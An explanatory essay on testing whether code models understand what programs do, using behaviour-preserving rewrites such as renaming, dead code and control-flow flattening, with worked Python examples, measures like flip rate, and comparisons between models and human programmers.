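# Do Code Models Understand What Programs Do? Evidence from Rewrites That Preserve Behaviour

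## What is an equivalence-preserving rewrite, and what would understanding a program mean?

A code model is a neural network that takes program text as input. The term covers both early classifiers that predicted a name for a single function and the large language models that now write and repair whole projects. A common way to test such a model is to rewrite a program to change its text but not its behaviour, then compare the model's answers before and after. If the answers differ, many researchers conclude that the model has learned how code looks and not what it does.

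The method comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. A tester who doesn't know what sin(1.3) should be can still check a sine routine, because sin(x) and sin(π − x) must be equal. In tests of code models, the original and rewritten programs take the place of x and π − x. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers that apply the idea to code models and noted that the literature has no settled vocabulary, with "adversarial attacks", "counterfactual examples" and "obfuscation" often referring to the same procedure.

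### Syntax, semantics and equivalence

A program's syntax is its written form, and its semantics is the outputs and effects it produces for each input when it runs. A text search can show whether a program contains a `while` loop, which is a question about syntax, but searching for particular words cannot show whether the program ever returns a negative number, because that depends on its semantics.

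Two programs P and Q are equivalent if they give the same result on every input. "Result" needs a broad reading here, since some programs crash and some never stop. *Program Equivalence*, a textbook chapter with machine-checkable proofs, deals with the second problem for a small teaching language: from any starting state, the two programs must either both run forever or both stop in the same final state. For a language like Python one adds errors to the list. If ⟦P⟧(x) stands for what P does on input x, where the possible values are a returned result, a particular error, or a special symbol for running forever, then P and Q are equivalent when

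⟦P⟧(x) = ⟦Q⟧(x) for every x.

An equivalence-preserving rewrite is an edit that turns a program into an equivalent program. Equivalence does not depend on speed, memory use or readability, so a slow program and a fast one can be equivalent.

### A worked example

This Python function counts how many numbers in a list exceed a limit.

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for value in values:
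        if value > limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

For the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 5, `count` is 0, 1, 1 and 2 after successive passes through the loop, and the function returns 2.

The words `count_above`, `values`, `limit`, `value` and `count` are identifiers, names that the programmer chose. Replacing them consistently, here and wherever other code calls the function, changes nothing about what the program computes. The new names can be neutral:

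```python
def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        if d > b:
            c += 1
    return c
```

Or they can be misleading:

```python
def find_largest(numbers, start):
    largest = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number > start:
            largest += 1
    return largest
```

Both versions return 2 on the same input. Someone who skimmed the misleading one would probably guess 9, the largest number in the list. Renaming can also be less misleading than this. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of replacement names: plain placeholders such as `var1`, strings of near-identical characters, words from an unrelated field such as medicine, and names that imply the wrong behaviour.

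Structural rewrites alter something other than names. Here is the original with its loop restated:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(values):
        if values[i] > limit:
            count += 1
        i += 1
    return count
```

And here it is with dead code, meaning code that can never affect the result:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
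    count = 0
    spare = 10
    for value in values:
        if value > limit:
            count += 1
        if spare < 0:
            count = 0
    return count
```

The variable `spare` is always 10, so the line that would reset the count never runs, and both versions return 2. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) applied these two kinds of rewrite to a standard set of test programs, along with one that swaps operands and one that swaps blocks of code.

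Now a version that differs from the original by a single character:

```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    count = 0
    for value in values:
        if value >= limit:
            count += 1
    return count
```

This one returns 3, because the 5 in the list now counts. The edit changes the program's meaning, yet leaves its text closer to the original than any of the four rewrites does. A model that relied on textual similarity would therefore group these programs wrongly. Tests can also miss the difference. On the list `[3, 8, 9]` with limit 5, the `>` and `>=` versions both return 2. Passing a set of tests shows only that two programs agree on those inputs, a limitation that *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) raises about test suites in general.

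The `while` version also has a limitation. It matches the original on lists, but if both functions are given the Python set `{3, 8, 5, 9}`, the original still returns 2 and the rewrite stops with an error, because a set has no numbered positions to look up. Every claim of equivalence applies to a range of permitted inputs, even if nobody states that range.

### Why no program can decide equivalence, and why simple rewrites are still safe

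No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have it or none do. "Behaves exactly like `count_above`" is a property that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem applies. Suppose a perfect equivalence checker existed. For any program A, we could write a new function that runs A, discards its output, and then does the counting. The new function is equivalent to `count_above` if A eventually stops, and otherwise it never returns anything. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, but this is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

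The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." A researcher who builds a rewrite test has a much easier task than finding a general method, because they start from one program and apply a rule that someone has already proved safe for every program it fits. *Program Equivalence* calls such a rule sound. The chapter proves soundness for inserting a command that does nothing and for unrolling one turn of a loop, and it leaves as an exercise the proof for swapping the two branches of an `if` while negating the condition. It also proves that equivalence is a congruence, which means that replacing one part of a program with an equivalent part leaves the whole program equivalent, so a proof about a three-line loop still applies when that loop is inside a thousand-line program.

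Those proofs concern a tiny language, and a rule can go wrong in many more ways in Python, as the set example showed. So test builders usually run the rewritten code as well.

### The tasks, and which answers should survive a renaming

Researchers test code models on a fairly small number of tasks. For some of these tasks, a neutral renaming should not change the correct answer. For others, whether it does depends on what counts as the same answer.

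| Task | What the model produces | Should the right answer survive a neutral renaming? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming or summarising a function | A name or a short description | Only in part: the behaviour is the same, but evidence of the programmer's purpose is gone |
| Classifying a function as buggy or safe | A label | Yes, unless the old names were the only statement of what the code should do |
| Completing a function | The missing code | Yes in behaviour; the text should use the new names |
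| Output prediction | The value a program returns on a given input | Yes, exactly |
| Judging equivalence | "Equivalent" or "not equivalent" | Yes, exactly |
| Repairing a repository | A change to one or more files | Yes in behaviour, provided the bug report uses the new names too |

Summaries are hard to use as a test of understanding. Le and colleagues describe code as having a structural channel, which determines what the program does, and a naming channel, which conveys what the programmer meant by it. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a class that implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, the model described the game and its winning conditions. With the names obscured, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned a game. The second summary is worse, but every statement in a summary like that could be true of the code, and a human reader would have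 lost the same clues.

Whether a function has a bug can depend on its name as well as its behaviour. The `>=` version above has a bug if it is called `count_above`, since 5 is not above 5. If it is renamed `f`, it behaves the same way, but the name no longer implies that it should do something else. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives bug detection as an example of a task that depends on semantics alone, which seems right for crashes and memory errors.

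Completion needs a different standard. If `count` has been renamed `c`, the correct last line changes from `return count` to `return c`, and a model that still wrote `count` would produce a broken program. Pei and colleagues call a function f invariant under a rewrite g if f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning that rewriting the program x doesn't change the answer. They call f equivariant if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), meaning that the answer changes in the same way as the program. They mainly study reordered statements, but the distinction also applies to renaming, where a label should be invariant and a completion should be equivariant.

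That leaves output prediction and equivalence judging as the tasks where a model has the fewest good reasons to change its answer after a rewrite. The standard test of output prediction is *CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark of short Python functions, each with an input whose output the model must state. Equivalence judging is harder in principle because, as *EquiBench* (2025) points out, it requires reasoning over all possible inputs, while output prediction involves only one. But it usually has just two possible answers, so a model can get many right by luck or by judging how similar the programs look.

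Even in output prediction, results depend heavily on how the experimenter words the task. Spiess and colleagues collected inputs that make the *CRUXEval* functions crash or loop forever, and counted the error as the correct output. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, identified the right error in about 15% of these cases under the benchmark's standard prompt, which never mentions errors. When the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, the figure rose to about 81%. Most of the original failure, then, came from a mismatch between the formal definition of behaviour and what the prompt appeared to require.

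### Kinds of code model

Asgari and colleagues sort code models into three families. The earliest are networks trained directly on code for one task, often using its syntax tree, the nested structure a parser finds in a program (a function containing a loop containing a condition). One of these, code2vec, turns a snippet into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second family, pretrained code models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, learns general patterns from large collections of public code, for example by filling in hidden words, and is then trained further on a specific task. The third is general-purpose large language models, which learn from books, papers and web text as well as code and can attempt most tasks from a written instruction.

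When answering directly, a large language model gives its answer at once. Reasoning models learn in training to write out long intermediate steps first. For `count_above`, those steps could list the value of `count` after each number, which makes the task much easier than producing "2" in one go. Agents are systems that wrap a language model in tools for editing files and running commands. An agent can run `count_above`, so it doesn't need to predict what the function returns. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) therefore separates predicting from running, and tests whether a model can determine a program's behaviour without handing the computation to a tool.

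### What "understand" means in this literature

All these experiments distinguish between two ways a model can succeed on a program it has not seen before. It can track the program's behaviour, which is called semantic generalisation, or rely on familiar names and patterns, which is called lexical generalisation. Both produce the same right answers on ordinary code, so researchers need a working definition of understanding that separates them, and three are in common use.

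One is invariant behaviour. Pei and colleagues state it as a requirement on a model m: for every program c and every behaviour-preserving rewrite g in some chosen set, m(g(c)) = m(c). The usual measurement is the flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes after a rewrite. It needs no correct answers to compare against, which makes it cheap. It also means that a model which labels every function "safe" has a perfect flip rate of zero, so the number is worth little without accuracy beside it. (Whether invariance is the right criterion at all is a matter of dispute.)

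In another sense, a model understands a program to the extent that it can correctly state what the program will do when run. *CRUXEval* treats following a few simple steps of execution as a basic requirement for a code model. Spiess and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a model that really understood a function would be right about it on every input. They generated ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. On the one original input per function, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were both right 99% of the time, but GPT-5.2 got every input right for only 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro.

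Under the remaining definition, a model understands a program if the model's internal activations carry information about the states the program passes through as it runs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) defines a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states on one input. In the trace of `count_above` on the list above, `count` takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. Researchers test for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from the activations. Jin and Rinard did this with a model that had learned to write programs for a simulated robot. The training text contained inputs, outputs and programs but never the states in between, so the model could not have copied those states from the text.

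The property a probe tests for need not correspond to equivalence. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probe for the role a variable plays, such as accumulating a total or holding the best value so far. A program that finds a minimum and one that finds a maximum can both have a variable in that last role, though they compute different things. The `while` version of `count_above` has a variable `i` that steps through positions, but the equivalent `for` version has no such variable. A model could therefore represent roles very well and still be poor at judging equivalence.

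Predicting programs' outputs well also doesn't guarantee that a model can prove programs equivalent. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs. They asked for proofs that a computer could check, because a model might call two programs equivalent just because they look similar. Without feedback from the checker, the share of acceptable proofs ranged from 36% to 94% across models. Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest share, even though it had correctly predicted the outputs of both programs for more than 90% of the pairs.

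## Does a changed answer show that a model has not learned semantics?

Written out in full, the argument from a changed answer to a missing understanding has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The correct answer to the task depends only on what the program does.
2. The rewrite leaves what the program does unchanged.
3. A system that works out its answer from what the program does will give the same answer before and after the rewrite.
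4. This model gives a different answer.
5. So this model works out its answer from something else.

Suppose a model m answers from behaviour alone, so that its answer to a program P is m(P) = h(⟦P⟧), where h is some rule for turning behaviour into answers. If Q is equivalent to P, then ⟦Q⟧ = ⟦P⟧, and so m(Q) = m(P). One pair of equivalent programs with different answers is therefore enough to show that the model does not answer from behaviour alone, but it does not show how much the model relies on behaviour. A model that traced programs correctly nine times in ten and was misled by a name the tenth time would fail this test, and so would a model that looked only at names.

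Some researchers have drawn much stronger conclusions than others from results like this. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested models on Python programs that began by swapping the names of two built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`, so the correct code that followed had to use each name in place of the other. In their main experiment, every model rated ordinary-looking but wrong code as more likely than the correct code. They drew the strong conclusion that language models "still lack a deep, abstract understanding of the content they manipulate".

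Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, drew a much weaker conclusion after testing small language models on code with misleading names. They called the errors a "localized, atom-level failure rather than global structural degradation", where an atom is a single element of the program, such as a name or a keyword. By this interpretation, a model can misjudge a name and still understand the rest of the program fairly well.

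The algebra supports the weak conclusion, but the strong one needs further evidence and requires all the premises to hold. A careful experimenter can check whether a rewrite preserves behaviour, though the other premises are harder to verify.

### When names are evidence

The correct answer often depends on more than a program's behaviour. The Minesweeper example showed this for summaries, since nothing in the grid updates explicitly indicates that the programmer was writing a game. The same applies to bug detection, where a small calculation shows how much a name can matter.

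Suppose a reviewer is checking a function that counts the numbers greater than or equal to a limit. Assume, for illustration, that programmers type the wrong comparison sign 5% of the time. If the function's name is `f`, and programmers want "above" and "at least" equally often, there is a 5% chance that the sign is a mistake. Now let the name be `count_above`, and assume that 90% of programmers who choose that name want to leave out the limit itself. Then

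P(bug) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

The function behaves the same under both names, but the chance of a bug is six times higher under one of them. A reviewer or model that flagged the function under that name and passed it under the other would be reasoning well.

This objection doesn't apply to output prediction, but even there names help a reader who is short of time. In ordinary code, a function called `count_above` nearly always counts something, so someone who can't finish tracing it will guess better by using the name. A misleading renaming will then change that reader's answers, even if they know exactly what every line means. The changed answers show that the reader relied on names, but not how well they could predict the output without them.

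### Same answer, harder question

The premise that a behaviour-tracking system gives the same answer both times is true of a perfect calculator. It is false of anything that makes slips, because a rewrite can add work. Here is `count_above` after control-flow flattening, a rewrite that programmers use to hide how code works. It cuts the function into pieces and uses a numbered state to decide which piece runs next:

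```python
def count_above(values, limit):
    state = 0
    while state < 3:
        if state == 0:
            count = 0
            i = 0
            state = 1
        elif state == 1:
            state = 2 if i < len(values) else 3
        elif state == 2:
            if values[i] > limit:
                count += 1
            i += 1
            state = 1
    return count
```

On the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]`, the original function goes through its loop four times. The flattened version goes through its outer loop ten times: once to set up, five times to check whether any numbers are left, and four times to process a number. If a solver only followed the execution and got each pass right with probability 0.97, it would be right about the original with probability 0.97⁴, or 89%, and about the flattened version with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. Its answers would change on many programs even though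 it used only the program's behaviour.

Some evidence fits this account. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that all seven models they compared did worse on flattened Python functions that had more states. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2, so the number of states accounted for only roughly 4% of the variation in correctness.

Extra work explains changed answers much better for structural rewrites than for renaming. Replacing `count` with `c` adds no steps. Near-identical names could cause a few mix-ups, but extra work is not a good explanation for a sharp drop in accuracy after a plain, readable renaming.

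An answer can also change by chance, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A model may give two different answers to the same unaltered program, so researchers have to compare the flip rate after a rewrite with the flip rate when the program stays the same.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when a test calls on that knowledge, because a system can know more than it shows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Yet they stare longer when psychologists show them an object floating without support, as if surprised. The babies know that unsupported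 objects fall, but poor control of their hands may hide that knowledge.

The distinction can also strengthen the evidence that a failure reflects a real gap in ability. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but its vocal tract might be the reason. So researchers raised one in a human family and taught it American Sign Language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone considers this better evidence of a real gap than a failure to speak. He asks for "species-fair" comparisons, in which the experimenter puts human limits on the machine, puts the machine's limits on humans, or adapts the task to each. His examples come mostly from image recognition, but the same method suits code.

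Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tried 21 ways of wording the output-prediction task and found that the wording strongly affected accuracy. When asked only for the output, Phi-4-mini, a small reasoning model from Microsoft, got none of 20 original functions right. When the prompt asked for a line-by-line simulation and included one worked example, it got 65% right. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so its score of zero was a poor measure of what it could do. Spiess and colleagues saw a similar jump when they told GPT-5.2 that errors were possible answers.

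Misleading names still lowered scores under the better prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 65% on the original functions and 45% on the misleadingly named ones, while SmolLM3-3B fell from 55% to 25%. Each score covers only 20 functions, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little, but nothing here suggests that clearer instructions fixed the problem. Claims of hidden competence should be tested this way. Anyone who credits a model with knowledge it failed to show should be able to name conditions under which it does show it, because otherwise no result could count against the model.

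Understanding may also come in degrees. GPT-5.2 often failed the every-input standard of Spiess and colleagues, but it would be odd to conclude that it understands nothing about Python code. A model might trace simple loops reliably but make mistakes on nested function calls, or answer correctly when names are neutral but not when they are misleading. Someone choosing or repairing a model would want to know these details, which "it does not understand programs" leaves out.

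### Why a stable answer is not enough

A stable answer is even weaker evidence of understanding than a changed answer is of ignorance. A model that gives every program the same answer has a flip rate of zero. An engineer could also preprocess each program by replacing its identifiers with `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of appearance. Renaming could then never change the model's answer, because the model would not see the original names, but it would understand programs no better than before.

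The versions of `count_above` from earlier show what else a test needs. The table gives three imaginary solvers' answers for the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 5.

| Version | Correct output | Solver that recalls the familiar function | Solver that goes by the names | Solver that traces the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutral names | 2 | 2 | A guess | 2 |
| Misleading names (`find_largest`) | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
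| `>=` in place of `>` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The solver that goes by the names gives itself away as soon as the names change. The one that recalls the familiar function is harder to catch. It has seen this function many times, recognises it under any names, and answers from memory. It is invariant, and it is also correct on all three equivalent versions. Only the one-character edit exposes it. A rewrite test therefore needs two companions: a check that the answers are right, and edits that do change the program's behaviour, to see whether the answer changes when it should. (Tests built on such edits have a literature of their own.)

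Once an experimenter has correct answers for every version, the flip rate might seem redundant, since a model that is right every time is automatically invariant. It still catches something that average accuracy can miss. Take a model that is right about 70 programs out of 100 before a rewrite and 70 after. If it lost ten programs and gained ten others, at least 20 of its answers changed, and the averages gave no hint of it. For tasks where the right answer stays the same, the two measures obey a simple inequality:

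|accuracy before − accuracy after| ≤ flip rate,

because a model can't go from right to wrong on a program without changing its answer. A fall of 12 points in accuracy means that at least 12% of the answers changed, and possibly many more.

### Do people pass?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues write that human programmers "intuitively understand and exploit" facts such as the harmlessness of renaming, but they tested no humans. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a bias in such comparisons called "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Psychologists have tested programmers for decades and found that rewrites that preserve a program's behaviour can affect how programmers read it.

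In the classic *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) proposed that experts know many "plans", stereotyped fragments such as a loop that keeps a running total, and "rules of discourse", the conventions for combining plans. Experts should then do well on conventional programs and lose much of their advantage on programs that work but break the conventions, and they did. According to *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, the unconventional programs were hard particularly for the more experienced programmers, because these programs did not bring to mind the plans they knew. One of the rules is not to include code that the program will not use. Adding dead code, a common rewrite in tests of code models, breaks that rule.

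*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reports from earlier experiments that experts also seem to rely on "beacons", lines that reveal what a program is for, while novices do not. So part of experts' skill at reading code is familiarity with how code usually looks. But novices are also worse at tracing execution and at reading code in a sensible order, according to a review of the field, *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022). When code is unconventional, experts can't rely on familiar patterns, but they can still trace its execution.

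An experiment by Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, comes closest to the tests that researchers now give to models. They asked 162 people with at least some Python experience to predict the exact output of ten short programs, and gave each person one randomly chosen version of each program. One program was a loop like this:

```python
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
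    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The last line is indented, so it belongs to the loop and runs four times. Blank lines don't change how a Python program runs. Yet the share of answers that wrongly treated "Done counting" as coming after the loop was 15% in the version without blank lines and 59% in the version with two. More experienced people were not measurably less likely to make this mistake.

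Names also misled many participants. Another program passed a variable with the value 4 to functions called `add_1` and `twice`, which computed new values but never returned them, so the variable stayed at 4. About half the participants got it wrong, and the typical wrong answer was 22, the result if the functions had done what their names describe. Some of them may not have known Python's rule for this case, since 94 of the 162 had used the language for a year or less. That explanation works less well for the blank lines, because people who were shown the compact version mostly got the same loop right. As the argument at the start of this section implies, the people misled by the blank lines were working out their answers from something other than behaviour, but few would conclude from this that they didn't know what a loop was.

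The most direct comparison is *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 computer science undergraduates answered output-prediction questions. The questions used 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Each student had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions, each about a different function, in a supervised room with a pencil and no computer tools. The misleading names came from other real code. For example, a function computing a number sequence might be called `smoothArea`. The altered control flow was of the kind shown above.

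| Version | All answers correct | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 43.3% | 37.5% |
| Neutral names | 38.7% | 21.3% | 52.5% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| Altered control flow | 34.2% | 25.8% | 42.6% |
| Neutral names and altered control flow | 31.1% | 15.9% | 48.2% |

The drops in the first column, from about two points for renaming to about nine for the combined rewrite, could be due to chance. Each figure in the column is based on between 106 and 131 answers. By a rough calculation, chance alone could move the difference between two versions by about 12 points in either direction.

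The averages also hide that neutral renaming halved accuracy in JavaScript but raised it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess, and that without them students traced the code. That could be right, but the rise in Python is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers used a different rewriting tool for each language. They also replaced every function's name with the placeholder `myFunct` in all versions except the misleading one, so even the "original" baseline lacked the most informative name.

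The response times are more informative. Students spent about 140 seconds on an original function and roughly a minute more on a rewritten one. When names were misleading, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, whereas for most other versions correct answers tended to be quicker. People can apparently avoid being misled by a bad name if they slow down, but many of these students did not slow down.

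One result from this study is weaker evidence than it has been taken to be. When Le, Nguyen and Nguyen split the students by experience, the "experts" improved under misleading names, from 40.5% to 55.6%, and the researchers took this as evidence that experts reason from structure rather than names. The experts were undergraduates who reported at least a year with a language. There were 15 for Python and 11 for JavaScript, with six people counted in both groups. The percentages fit 17 right answers out of 42 on the original functions and 15 out of 27 on the misleadingly named ones. If four of those 15 answers had been wrong, the experts would have scored about the same on both.

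### Seven small models on the same questions

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same 20 functions, in all five versions, to seven language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Four were reasoning models, two were specialised for code, and one was a general model trained to follow instructions. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the results are more useful for assessing the argument than for judging what the best models can do.

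The strongest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was right 63.8% of the time on the original functions, well above the students. Neutral renaming made almost no difference (64.2%). Misleading names lowered its accuracy to 51.8%, a larger drop than either control-flow rewrite caused. The model evidently did not need helpful names, but misleading ones could still lead it to wrong answers.

With misleading names, the model's score fell by 12 points overall and the students' by two, but the gap varied by language. In JavaScript, the model dropped from 58% to 38% and the students dropped nearly as far, from 43% to 26%. In Python, the model lost about five points and the students gained. The study included too few functions and students to establish that misleading names affected this model more than they affected the students.

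The researchers also asked whether the same items were hard for models and students. They ranked the items by accuracy for each and computed Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three. Reasoning models therefore seem to share some of the students' difficulties. The true agreement may be higher, because the 600 student answers were spread over 100 items, so student accuracy on each item is a noisy estimate from only about six answers.

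It is less clear what this agreement shows. Phi-4-mini matched the students most closely but was right only about 4% of the time across all the prompts. Qwen3-0.6B, which was right around 5% of the time, also matched them better than any of the three models without reasoning training. So a model can do better on the questions people find easier and still get nearly everything wrong, perhaps because questions with a true-or-false answer are easier for anybody. The measure also fails for a Python interpreter, which runs all ten Python functions correctly and so has no hard items to compare with anyone's. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary. Their warning applies here because there may be ways to be good at reading programs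 other than resembling a person.

### What human failure excuses

The human results show that a changed answer is not enough to conclude that a model has no grasp of semantics. By that reasoning, the people who misread a loop because of two blank lines and the experts who struggled with unconventional code would have no grasp of semantics either. The results also undermine any test that expects models to give the same answer after every behaviour-preserving rewrite on the assumption that programmers would.

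The student results do not show that models fail for the same reasons. One function in the student experiment returned 927 after a long series of additions, and only one of the 12 students who saw the original or misleadingly named version gave that answer. Many of the others guessed a small number. It is plausible that students working with a pencil ran out of memory and patience, but this explains the models' errors less well, since Le, Nguyen and Nguyen found that making the models keep track of an extra item while they worked had almost no effect on their scores. A researcher who wants to excuse a model's error because people make similar ones would have to show that the same limitation causes both.

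The comparison also depends on which humans are tested. Hansen and colleagues paid most of their participants 75 cents for ten programs, and 14 of the 50 undergraduates had never used Python. Their results are a fair standard for hurried or inexperienced reading. Professionals given an hour would set a different standard, which neither experiment measured.

Finally, a model's mistake still matters to people who rely on its answer, even if students might make the same one. For example, an attacker can give malicious code harmless-looking names, and a security team that asks a model to check the file needs to know what the code does.

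## How is a fair rewrite test built?

A changed answer is weak evidence about a model if the rewrite broke the program, made the task longer, or coincided with a random error. Most of the work of building a rewrite test is ruling out these explanations.

### From one program to two answers

The tester first picks a task whose correct answer the rewrite can't change. Published tests often don't meet this requirement. Of the 45 studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed, 29% tested models on naming methods and 18% on identifying a program's author. Good method names often resemble the names inside the method, and a program's style helps identify its author, so renaming removes real evidence in both cases. The reviewers recommend rewrites other than renaming for method naming. Output prediction avoids the problem, but it isn't in their list of tasks, which covers work up to September 2024.

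Next, a parser turns the program into a syntax tree, so that a rewriting tool can rename a variable without changing anything else. The tree represents variables, method names and strings as different kinds of node. A simple search-and-replace that changed `count` to `c` throughout a Python file would also turn `count_above` into `c_above`, break the call to the built-in list method in `values.count(3)`, and alter the message in `print("The count is", n)`.

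When a tool parses a program into a tree and prints it back out as text, it usually drops the comments and standardises the layout. A model could then lose points because a helpful comment had disappeared, and researchers might wrongly attribute the loss to the rewrite. To prevent this, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) also parsed and reprinted every original program in *CodeCrash*, a benchmark of output prediction on rewritten programs, and used the reprinted version as the baseline.

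The tool then applies the rewrite, and the tester checks that the result is equivalent. The tester can rely on a rule that someone has proved safe, but the rule's conditions are easy to forget. For example, the `while` version of `count_above` adds 1 to `i` at the end of each pass. If the loop body contained a `continue` statement, which skips the rest of the pass, `i` would stop increasing and the program would run forever.

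Another way to check that a rewrite preserves behaviour is to run both versions. Lam and colleagues ran each rewritten program on the inputs supplied with it, and Spiess and colleagues ran each one on the single input from the benchmark. One input is too few to establish equivalence, but it is enough for output prediction, because the question concerns only that input and running the program gives the correct answer. For bug detection, matching outputs on the tested inputs are not enough, because a bug might appear only on an input that nobody tried.

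For simple code, a solver can check every possible input at once. The tester translates both versions into logical formulas and uses the solver to search for an input on which they differ. For `value > limit` and `limit < value`, the solver finds none, because the two expressions give the same result for every pair of integers. Loops are harder to check because they may run any number of times. Testers often set a maximum number of iterations, and the guarantee then holds only for lists short enough to stay within it.

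Finally, the tester gives the model both versions, in separate conversations so that it can't copy its earlier answer, and compares the answers. For this comparison, Spiess and colleagues evaluated them as Python expressions, so that `'ab'` and `"ab"` counted as the same.

### Rewrite families

The choice of rewrite determines what a changed answer can show.

| Family | Example | What it isolates |
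|---|---|---|
| Neutral renaming | `count` → `v1` | Whether the model needs informative names |
| Misleading renaming | `count_above` → `find_largest` | Whether false names override the code |
| Cross-domain renaming | `limit` → `dosage` | Whether words from an unrelated field distract the model |
| Operand swap | `value > limit` → `limit < value` | Sensitivity to the order of a familiar expression |
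| Branch swap | `if p: A else: B` → `if not p: B else: A` | Handling of negation |
| Loop conversion | `for v in values:` → `while i < len(values):` | Dependence on the usual form of a loop |
| Dead code | add `if spare < 0: count = 0` | Ability to ignore code that never runs |
| Control-flow flattening | ordered steps → `while state < 3:` with numbered pieces | Ability to follow execution without help from the layout |
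| Constant folding | `60 * 60 * 24` → `86400` | Effect of removing a calculation |

Some comparisons between rows are more informative than any single row. Neutral renaming removes information, while misleading renaming also adds false information, so the difference between their scores estimates the harm done by the false information. Constant folding, which replaces `2 * 4` with `8`, is unusual because it makes a program easier to trace. Its reverse makes tracing harder. If a model's errors come from slips in long calculations, its accuracy should rise after folding and fall after the reverse. There is no reason to expect that pattern if the errors come only from unfamiliar text.

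Asgari and colleagues counted 121 different rewrites in the literature, but most studies use the same few. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead code in 64.5% and changes to control flow in 58%. Only about 6% replace calls to one library with equivalent calls to another, although programmers do this regularly. There is therefore much more evidence about names than about other aspects of code. The reviewers attribute this imbalance to convenience, because renaming is easy to automate and unlikely to break anything. Most of the studies (33 of 45) cover Java.

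### The measures

Let x be one of n original programs, T(x) its rewritten version, y the correct answer and m(x) the model's answer. The two basic measures are

accuracy drop = share of programs with m(x) = y − share of programs with m(T(x)) = y

flip rate = share of programs with m(T(x)) ≠ m(x).

Researchers report accuracy drops either in percentage points or relative to the starting score, and the choice can change the ranking of models. When Lam and colleagues applied a combination of structural rewrites to *CRUXEval* programs, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 8.8 points from 68%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 8.5 points from 36%. The drops are nearly equal in points, but Llama lost 24% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V3 lost 13%.

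Papers also define flip rates differently. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) counts a flip only when an answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and it leaves out programs that the rewrite did not alter. Leaving those programs out matters a great deal for rare rewrites. If a loop conversion applies to 10 programs out of 100 and flips 6 answers, the flip rate is 6% over all programs and 60% over the ones that changed.

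With k rewrites of each program, a tester can also ask how the model does on the worst of them. Let x₀ be the original, x₁ to x_k the rewritten versions, and L a loss, meaning a number that is larger for worse answers. Then

worst-case loss for a program = max over j of L(x_j)

all-correct share = share of programs with m(x_j) = y for every j from 0 to k.

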